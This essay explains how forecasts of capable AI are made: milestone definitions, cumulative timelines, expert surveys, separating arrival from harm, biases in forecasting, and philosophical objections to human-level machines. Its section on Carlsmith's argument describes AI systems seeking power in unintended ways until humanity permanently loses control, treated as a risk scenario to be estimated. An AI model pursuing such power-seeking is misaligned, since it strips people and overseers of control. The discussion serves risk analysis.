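# Whether and when capable AI will be built: how the forecasts are made

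## What forecasters of AI are predicting

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet they still do office work less well than an ordinary employee and lose money when left alone to run a small business. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and a few small organisations try to estimate whether people will build systems without such gaps, and by what year. They usually ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. That question combines several, and people who seem to disagree by decades are often answering different ones.

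AI is hard to forecast in large part because its abilities are currently uneven. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

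AI models have done worse at running businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each start and run five online businesses. The fifteen businesses made twelve sales in total and all lost money, according to the results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and 77 hours. Few human founders would make a profit in that time either.

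A longer experiment with an older model supports the same conclusion. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café, while human baristas did the physical work. The agent secured permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it missed the bread order, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs said this happened because old orders dropped out of the text the model can take in at once. After about four weeks the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

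Most measurements of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let testers compare one model with another and sometimes with people. Scores tend to overstate how much useful work a model can do because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes with about $15,500 on average in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of running a vending-machine business for a year, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in its five real businesses.

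Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, tried to close the gap by giving models the staff's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models earned 65% of the marks on average. In a test the following month, reported in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Forecasters also track inputs to a model such as training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform while the model learns, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but compute alone does not determine a model's ability, because a better training method produces a more capable model with the same number of operations.

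### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three dates, because a company could finish a system that can do every office job without anything changing outside the company that day. Capability arrives when the system first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when people have built it into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects show up on a large scale in productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states.

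The gaps between these dates can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across manufacturing. This precedent shows that a delay is possible, but it is a weak guide to the delay's length, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch) and a capable enough AI might help with its own introduction. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, one researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be correct.

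### The milestones, tried on one hard case

Each common milestone is a threshold of ability or effect and belongs to one of these stages, though forecasters do not always say which. It can be unclear whether a milestone has been reached if a system, like an exaggerated version of today's, can prove famous theorems but cannot run a shop.

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. This definition doesn't settle whether a system that can prove theorems but can't run a shop is AGI. The definition requires only "most" work, so failing at one trade would not disqualify the system. But the weakness that makes it fail at shopkeeping, such as losing track of last week's orders, would probably hurt its performance in many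 other jobs too.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI less strictly, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This leaves out physical work and dealings with other people, including much of what a shopkeeper does, and Mollick grants that it leaves out most actual jobs. Mollick judged Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI by this definition.

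*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports on a standing panel of experts and forecasters, sets a far higher bar. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Managing an online shop is one such occupation, so a theorem-prover that cannot do it would not qualify, however many theorems it proved.

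*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Running a shop involves many tasks, so the answer is again no. The survey also has a milestone for whole jobs, full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Shopkeeper is an occupation, so the answer is no here too. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Older forecasts need care because Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey used HLMI for an easier milestone, a machine that can do most professions at least as well as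 a typical human.

Transformative AI belongs to the third stage. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2016, meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this, for instance as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Testing the system could not settle the hard case here, because the definition depends on the system's effects on the world. The system would qualify if its mathematics led to a flood of new technology, even if it did no other work, but not if its theorems stayed in the journals.

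The narrowest milestone is the Automated Coder, defined by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The ability to run a shop is irrelevant to this milestone, and the ability to prove theorems is nearly irrelevant. An AI that proves theorems qualifies if it can also do the full range of a software engineer's coding work. Forecasters focus on coding because AI that writes software can speed up AI development.

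### How to read a timeline

A forecast for any of these milestones assigns probabilities to different arrival dates, and forecasters call it a timeline. They usually write it as a cumulative distribution F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. The median date is the year in which F reaches 50%, and the tails are the small probabilities of a very early or very late arrival. If F levels off at 80%, the remaining 20% is the probability that the milestone never arrives. This possibility is one reason to quote medians instead of averages, since an average date is undefined when "never" has any probability. A forecaster who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median date either.

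Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, at the end of 2026.

| Chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 30% | 5% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 65% | 90% |
| 2100 | 75% | 95% |
| Left over for later or never | 25% | 5% |

Ana and Ben both have a median forecast of 2040, but Ana puts the chance of capable AI in the next five years at 30%, and Ben puts it at 5%. Ana might think that today's methods are either nearly sufficient or missing something that nobody knows how to supply, while Ben expects steady progress with a fair amount of work left to do. For anyone planning the next five years, this difference matters much more than the shared median.

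Ana's and Ben's medians would differ after five years without the milestone. If 2031 ends without it, and they have learned nothing else, each has to remove the probability they gave to the years that have passed and rescale the rest. Ana has 70% left. Half of that is 35%, which added to the 30% she removed makes 65%, so her new median is the year by which she originally gave the milestone a 65% chance, 2060. Ben's median moves by about a year, to 2041. A forecaster's median can therefore move by twenty years without the forecaster changing their mind about anything.

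Real timelines tend to be skewed like Ana's, with much of the probability early and a long tail of later dates. Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. That puts only 20% on the five years between those dates and leaves 20% for later or never. Part of the reason for the long tail is that computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads any late arrival over more years. One of the forecasters wrote in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that, as a result, evidence that arrival will be later could leave them less certain of the date.

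Some published forecasts need adjusting before they can be compared. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists by the strict definition above. The institute's summary puts the median date at 2050, but the experts gave their dates on the assumption that this does happen before 2100. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 removes that assumption, so 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, 50% by 2050 becomes 40%, and 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. This moves the median date from 2050 to the late 2050s and leaves a 20% chance that it happens after 2100 or never. The adjustment is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.

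### One survey, two dates

The survey by Grace and colleagues shows most clearly how much the choice of milestone matters. In October 2023, they asked one group of researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another about full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecast of the 1,714 people asked about HLMI gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047. For the 774 asked about FAOL, the year was 2116.

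In principle the gap should be close to zero, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. They suggest, among other things, that the FAOL group had just been thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that some respondents answered about adoption, although they were asked to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues misread the question in this way when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

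Neither figure accounts for the possibility that the event never happens. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) took three pairs of year and probability from each person, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. This type of curve always approaches 100% over time, even if the person thought the event might never happen.

Researchers forecast both dates in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. In the same survey, researchers also estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050.

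## Why arrival and harm are judged separately

People's beliefs about when capable AI will arrive often depend on how they feel about the prospect. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, described this problem in one of the objections he considered to the idea that machines could think, which he named "Heads in the Sand" (Turing 1950). It starts from the claim that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful" and concludes that we should hope and believe they can't. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly but that it influences most who think about the question. He expected its influence to be strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate.

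How bad an outcome would be is a separate question from whether it can happen, and the objection gives no reason to link them. An earthquake is no less likely to strike a city because many people live there. The hopeful version of the argument fails for the same reason, since the benefits of an AI that cured cancer are no evidence that anyone can build it.

People sometimes stop projects they expect to be dangerous, so fear of AI can be relevant to a forecast of whether it will be built. But a forecaster who relies on this needs evidence about what governments and companies will do, and the forecaster's own fear doesn't provide it.

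### One risk figure, two opposite forecasts

Let A be the arrival of capable AI by some date, and H a catastrophe that it causes. Then

P(A and H) = P(A) × P(H | A)

where P(H | A) is the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that the AI arrives. Take two more invented forecasters. Cleo gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and thinks that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Dan gives AGI only a 10% chance by 2040 but puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it comes. Both of them arrive at a risk of 5%.

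If a survey included only a question about the overall risk, Cleo and Dan would both answer 5%, though they disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive and how likely it is to cause harm if it does, the two questions that evidence could settle. If a company built AGI tomorrow, Cleo's risk would rise to 10% and Dan's to 50%. News about what AI can do should mostly change their views on arrival, while news about how well people can control it should mostly change their views on harm. Someone who knows only the 5% can't tell whose estimate a given piece of news would change more.

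The chance of harm can also depend on when the AI arrives, since a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. Suppose catastrophe has a 20% chance if AGI comes before 2035 and a 5% chance if it comes afterwards. A forecaster who is certain of AGI by 2070 could put the risk anywhere from 5% to 20%, depending on how likely they think it is to arrive before 2035. Forecasters therefore need a timeline to estimate the risk, but they can estimate the timeline on its own, at least until people's reactions to the risk start to change it.

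Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the problem further. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, laid out six premises about what will be true by 2070. Each assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.
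2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
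6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Only the first premise is about arrival. Its threshold differs from the definitions of AGI above, because a system that excelled at science and persuasion could meet it while failing at most ordinary jobs. The incentives in the second premise affect whether anyone deploys the systems, and the rest of the argument is about harm.

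Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%. Carlsmith gave the first premise, which concerns the arrival of capable AI, a probability of 65%, which leaves about 8% for the other five taken together. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%. Expecting capable AI sooner can't explain the whole increase, since complete certainty about the first premise would have raised the total only to about 8%. Carlsmith must have come to think that at least one of the later premises was more likely.

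Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the same split in an essay competition. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) required each essay to address exactly one of two questions. The first was the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043. The second was the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe through losing control of an AGI system, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries.

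The judges disagreed widely on both questions, with probabilities from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. A judge's two answers can't be multiplied to get an overall risk, because the dates don't match. Suppose a judge gives AGI a 20% chance by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2070, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if AGI arrives by 2070. The risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 is then 6%. Multiplying the two contest answers, 20% and 10%, gives only 2%, because it leaves out AGI that arrives between 2043 and 2070.

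### Do hopes and fears distort probabilities?

Turing had no data on wishful thinking, but psychologists have since tested whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. This effect, called desirability bias, has been harder to demonstrate than most people would guess. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experiments and called the evidence "surprisingly thin".

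People's hopes and expectations are correlated. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Voters' preferences may have shaped their predictions, but some voters may have backed the candidate they expected to win, and what voters knew about a candidate may have shaped both. The same problem affects any comparison of AI forecasters. An engineer who joined an AI company because AGI seemed near looks the same in a survey as one who came to think AGI was near after receiving the company's shares.

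Krizan and Windschitl therefore counted only experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and whose participants couldn't control the outcome. Most of these used games of chance, often with marked cards. In the original version, from 1951, a psychologist showed children packs of cards and told them what share of each pack were picture cards. Drawing a picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. Before each draw, the children said whether they expected a picture card. When only one card in ten was a picture card, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point.

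Adults do this too, though much less. Across 12 samples with 841 participants, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't. If half of a group predicts a marked card when it would cost them money, that ratio implies about 69% would predict it when it would earn them money.

The effect disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction. In nine samples with 286 people, making an outcome desirable changed the average judgement by 0.01 standard deviations. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people assess the odds realistically, but when they have to make what feels like an arbitrary guess, they guess the outcome they'd like. For example, if half the cards in a pack are marked, either guess is equally likely to be right, so people may as well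 pick the one they'd prefer.

AI forecasters can't calculate the odds as they could for a draw from a known deck of cards, so experiments on contests and other real events are a better comparison. In these, Krizan and Windschitl found that people gave higher probabilities to outcomes they wanted, but the effect was small (0.20 standard deviations, from five experiments with 409 people). In two of the experiments, people were arbitrarily divided into teams for a darts match, and each team's members rated their own side's chances a few percentage points higher than their opponents rated them. This difference may not be wishful thinking, since people also like to think well of their own group.

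Evidence from outside the laboratory is stronger. Massey and colleagues (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, followed sports fans through a season and found that they were as overoptimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. By comparing fans of different teams across different match-ups, they traced the optimism to what the fans wanted. This casts doubt on whether AI forecasters will correct themselves as evidence comes in, although fans have less reason to be accurate than professional forecasters.

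None of these experiments was about AI, so they don't measure how large the bias is in AI timelines. They do suggest that forecasters should give probabilities, because people tend to guess the outcome they want when asked a yes-or-no question such as "Will AGI arrive by 2035?"

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, found that people judged an outcome more likely when it was more harmful, contrary to what we might expect from wishful thinking. They showed people a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree in an orchard, and asked for the chance that a farmer's daughter picking at random would take a bad apple. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and another that they were only sour. Both groups saw the same grids, but the group that read about poison gave higher estimates. When fewer than 5% of the trees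 were bad, people who thought the apples were sour put the chance at about 13% on average, and people who thought they were poisonous put it higher still. The effect was modest, accounting for about 9% of the variation between participants in the first experiment, and for 4% and 2% when the psychologists repeated it.

The effect seems to depend on whether anyone can act on the estimate. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, describes two further experiments about a plane that has to drop a bomb somewhere within a circle on a map. Part of the circle was river, where the bomb would do no harm, and the rest was either a crowded city or empty fields. People thought the bomb was equally likely to hit land in both versions. Nobody in the story could still act on that estimate, whereas the farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard.

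To test this, the psychologists reused the poisonous apples scenario. They told some people that the farmer had run out of ways to protect his daughter, and others that he was considering an electric fence and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates. A last experiment, about debris falling from training aircraft, had a similar result but is weaker evidence, because the overall test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant.

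Harris explains the pattern by the consequences of being wrong. Someone who underestimates their chance of having caught meningitis may see a doctor too late, while someone who overestimates it only wastes an appointment, so it is sensible to estimate high. In a forecast of AI, however, this leads to double counting. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 but reports 30% to be safe. A government that multiplies this by a 10% chance of catastrophe gets 3% instead of 2%. If it then adds its own safety margin, it has allowed for the same danger twice. It is better to keep the margin out of the probability and let the decision-maker add it openly.

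Vivid fears can also make people neglect probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people gripped by a frightening risk exaggerate the benefits of measures against it, which leads to harmful overreactions in private life and in politics. Cleo's 50% and Dan's 10% for arrival might sound much the same to someone that frightened.

### Who gains from an early or a late date

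Many arguments against worrying about AI put its arrival far in the future. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects examples, including claims that machines far more intelligent than people are hundreds or thousands of years away and the popular comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A distant date is convenient for someone who would rather not think about the danger. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that work on safety methods should begin now, because they may take even longer to develop and AI could arrive early. That is a reasonable argument about when to prepare, but it gives no reason to expect AGI early. They also sort sceptical views by the errors they see in them, which makes it easy to overlook people who expect AGI late for technical reasons but would be as worried as anyone if it came.

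People also have incentives to predict early dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, and that much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from employees of companies with an incentive to emphasise it. The companies keep the most informative data, such as internal measures of productivity, private. They have also influenced public measurements. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style to a public ranking, and the model it released was substantially different. People who warn about AI can also gain from early dates, since a danger five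 years away gets more attention than one fifty years away.

A company that profits from an early date can still be right about it. Rejecting the date for that reason repeats the heads-in-the-sand mistake of judging a forecast by someone's wishes, in this case the company's instead of one's own. It is more useful to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. An employee's impression that AI has doubled their output is hard to check from outside, and such impressions can be badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI coding tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but the trial is a good reason to measure output instead of asking people about it.

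### When fear changes the date

A better objection to judging arrival and harm separately is that people react to expected harm. If enough of them believe that AGI would be catastrophic, they may delay or stop it, and a forecast that ignores this will give too early a date.

As precedents, Carlsmith points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, that fewer nuclear weapons have spread than one might have predicted in 1950, and that people have held back from cloning humans mainly for ethical rather than technical reasons. "A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development," an entry listed on the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, applies the idea to AI. None of this shows how large the effect on AI would be. AI offers far greater military and commercial advantages than human cloning, for example.

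Fear can also bring the date forward, for instance if a government afraid of a rival's AI spends heavily on its own. Forecasts can have a similar effect without fear. Moore's Law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target for the semiconductor industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. A widely believed forecast of AGI by 2030 could likewise attract enough investment to come true, or alarm legislators into delaying AGI past that date.

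The formula can accommodate all this, because it doesn't require arrival and harm to be independent. But P(A) is harder to estimate, because it now requires forecasting politics as well as technology, and people who know a lot about training AI models may know very little about how parliaments behave. One way to separate the two is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else holds. In August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project decided that all its timelines would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Until then its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming that there would be none. The group considers forecasts made on this assumption more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is.

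Brendan Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 assumes that governments and companies don't slow AI down. A forecast of what will actually happen has to account for a possible slowdown. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slowdown occurs in 25 out of 100 possible futures and pushes two out of every three arrivals past January 2030. If slowdowns were equally common whether or not the technology was close, 15 of Halstead's 60 early arrivals would be affected. Ten of those would miss the date, which leaves a 50% chance.

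Slowdowns are probably more common when AI is advancing fast, though, because that is when it frightens people. The 25 slowdowns might then be spread like this:

| Out of 100 possible futures | No slowdown | Slowdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder technically feasible by January 2030 | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| Not feasible by then | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Now 21 of the 60 early arrivals include a slowdown and 14 of them miss the date, so the chance falls to 46%. The table also shows that "assuming no slowdown" can mean two different things. If nobody ever slowed AI down, the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 in 60 futures out of 100. But among the 75 futures in which nobody does slow it down, it arrives in 39, or 52%, because AI is already progressing slowly in many of them. The AI Futures Project's wording corresponds to the 60%.

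The conditional number is more useful for some purposes. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because a government can't tell from a bare 20% chance of an event whether it could change that chance. In the example, a government could compare 60% without a slowdown to 20% with one. A pension fund that can't influence AI policy needs the combined figure instead, and a reader who quotes the 60% without its condition gives the fund the wrong number.

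Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If January 2030 passes without an Automated Coder and a treaty has limited AI training in the meantime, nobody will be able to tell whether Halstead's forecast was good. Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating in advance how large a slowdown would violate the condition. A delay of a few weeks at one company would make little difference to a forecast with a spread of many years, but a ten-year ban on large training runs would clearly violate the condition.

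## Whether human-level machines are possible at all

The probability in a timeline forecast can level off below 100%. One reason would be that nobody can ever build a machine as capable as a person, in which case there would be no date to forecast. Philosophers and mathematicians began arguing about this long before there was a capable AI to test, and some of their objections included predictions that can now be checked.

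The argument that such machines are possible is short:

1. A physical system, the brain, produces human intelligence.
2. A machine can reproduce what that system does.
3. People can find a way to build such a machine.

So people can build a machine as capable as a person.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a philosophical paper about machines that surpass people, gives a similar argument about emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The first premise is that the brain is a system of parts that obey physical laws. Every other organ seems to be one, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The second is that a machine could do a brain's work without neurons, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without being made of muscle. Chalmers supports this by saying that computers can simulate physical processes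 as closely as we like. The third is that people are capable of building such a machine. Here Chalmers points to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems, and adds that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. People might also reach human-level AI through machine learning or by evolving programs.

The conclusion contains no date. If the premises are true now, they were also true in 1850, when nobody could have built human-level AI. Chalmers claimed only that it would come "before long", which he took to mean within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevented it. He guessed that it had a better than even chance of arriving by 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it by 2040. The three premises don't support these estimates, which he based on his reading of the history of AI, where he thought software had been a bigger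 obstacle than hardware.

### Souls, consciousness and the Chinese room

Dualists reject the first premise because they think the mind, or part of it, isn't physical. René Descartes, the best-known dualist, thought an immaterial soul does our thinking and acts on the body through the brain. Such a soul would rule out human-level AI only if it changed what people do in a way no machine could copy. If consciousness is nonphysical but accompanies brain activity without affecting it, a machine without consciousness could still do the same work. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for the strong kind this objection needs, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

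In 1637, Descartes predicted that no machine could ever put words together to give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Chatbots now do this routinely. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI for five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. When the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a persona, the judges chose it 73% of the time. Descartes also predicted that a machine might do some things as well as we do, or better, but would always fail at others because it had no general power of reason. This prediction has held up better so far, given that AI can prove difficult theorems but couldn't keep a café supplied with bread. A dualist can accept the failure of the first prediction by conceding that conversation doesn't need a soul, but each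 such concession leaves fewer abilities that a soul is needed to explain.

Other arguments from consciousness accept that the brain is physical. The most famous is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, someone who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside looks up the shapes, writes the shapes that the rules give as a response, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the person inside understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

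Many philosophers reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and would still understand nothing. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were about Chinese contract law, the people outside would get sound legal advice even if, as Searle claims, nobody in the room understands it. Chalmers also sets the objection aside, by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. Forecasters' milestones are behavioural too, since none of them requires a machine to understand its tasks.

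No AI result could therefore refute Searle, and his argument gives no reason to expect capable AI later. The same is true of the point that machines don't feel anything. The computer Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without needing to feel anything. *Can artificial intelligence reach human thought?* (Fokas, 2023) quotes his remark that it at least "was not enjoying beating me".

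### When a lack of understanding is supposed to show

Fokas, a mathematician at Cambridge, also thinks that machines' lack of understanding limits what they can achieve, and we can test this claim. One of his examples is the Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that readers need knowledge of the world to resolve. If councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Fokas wrote in December 2023 that AI still did poorly at this, citing a report on a 2016 contest. By 2019, a language model could already get about 90% of the original set right.

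His other example is creative mathematics. Fokas had worked on the Lindelöf hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the Riemann zeta function can grow. The key step was a new identity, which he says came from unconscious processes and a vague idea rather than from pursuing a specific goal. He argues that this kind of creativity is "nonalgorithmic" and much harder to program. But mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, so Alpöge's proof with Claude settles both. Fokas could reply that proving a famous conjecture is a specific goal, and that a person chose it. Even so, the example no longer shows that machines can't reach some kind of mathematical result.

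Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, revives a still older objection. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody could have ordered a machine to carry out the steps. A defender of Lovelace might say that engineers did know how to order the machine to learn and that everything else followed from that, but then the objection is compatible with any achievement, including a machine that outperforms people at every job.

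Fraser, a medical researcher, makes the objection more specific by saying that software can't come up with an original hypothesis and ways to test it "without direction". If a request to look for something interesting in a dataset counts as direction, then most junior scientists work under direction too. Fraser also states that a machine can't surpass human general intelligence. None has yet, but he supports this claim mostly by saying that software merely computes and by citing the physicist Roger Penrose, who tried to prove that human thinking goes beyond computation.

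### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the first well-known version of this proof in 1961, and Penrose developed it from 1989 onwards. Both relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check. Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement about numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. If F could prove G(F), it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving the opposite of G(F). A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite, so if F is consistent, it can't prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

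Lucas's argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a machine can match my mathematical reasoning. Then the statements it can prove are those of some formal system F.
2. The machine can't prove G(F).
3. I can see that G(F) is true.
4. So I can do something that the machine can't, and it doesn't match my reasoning after all.

The argument goes wrong at the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To prove G(F) itself, which F can't do if it is consistent, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe his own reasoning, and nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't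 prove its own consistency, so if Lucas were a machine, we should expect him to be unable to prove that he was consistent.

Penrose later tried to avoid this problem with another version of the argument, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes in an appendix before arguing against it. Suppose that "I am F", meaning that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans. I trust those methods never to prove anything false, so I also trust F′, the system we get by adding the statement "I am F" to F. Then G(F′) must be true, and F′ can't prove it. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true using only human methods and the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove anything that follows from those. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

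To reach the contradiction, though, I must assume that I am F and also be certain that my methods never prove anything false. Someone who accepts that their methods might contain an error, as Frege's did, can't conclude that G(F′) is true, so the argument fails. Penrose's reasoning rules out only a machine that knows exactly which formal system it is and is rightly certain of its own reliability. Human mathematicians aren't in that position either, because we don't know which formal system describes us, if one does, and it would presumably be far too large for anyone to understand.

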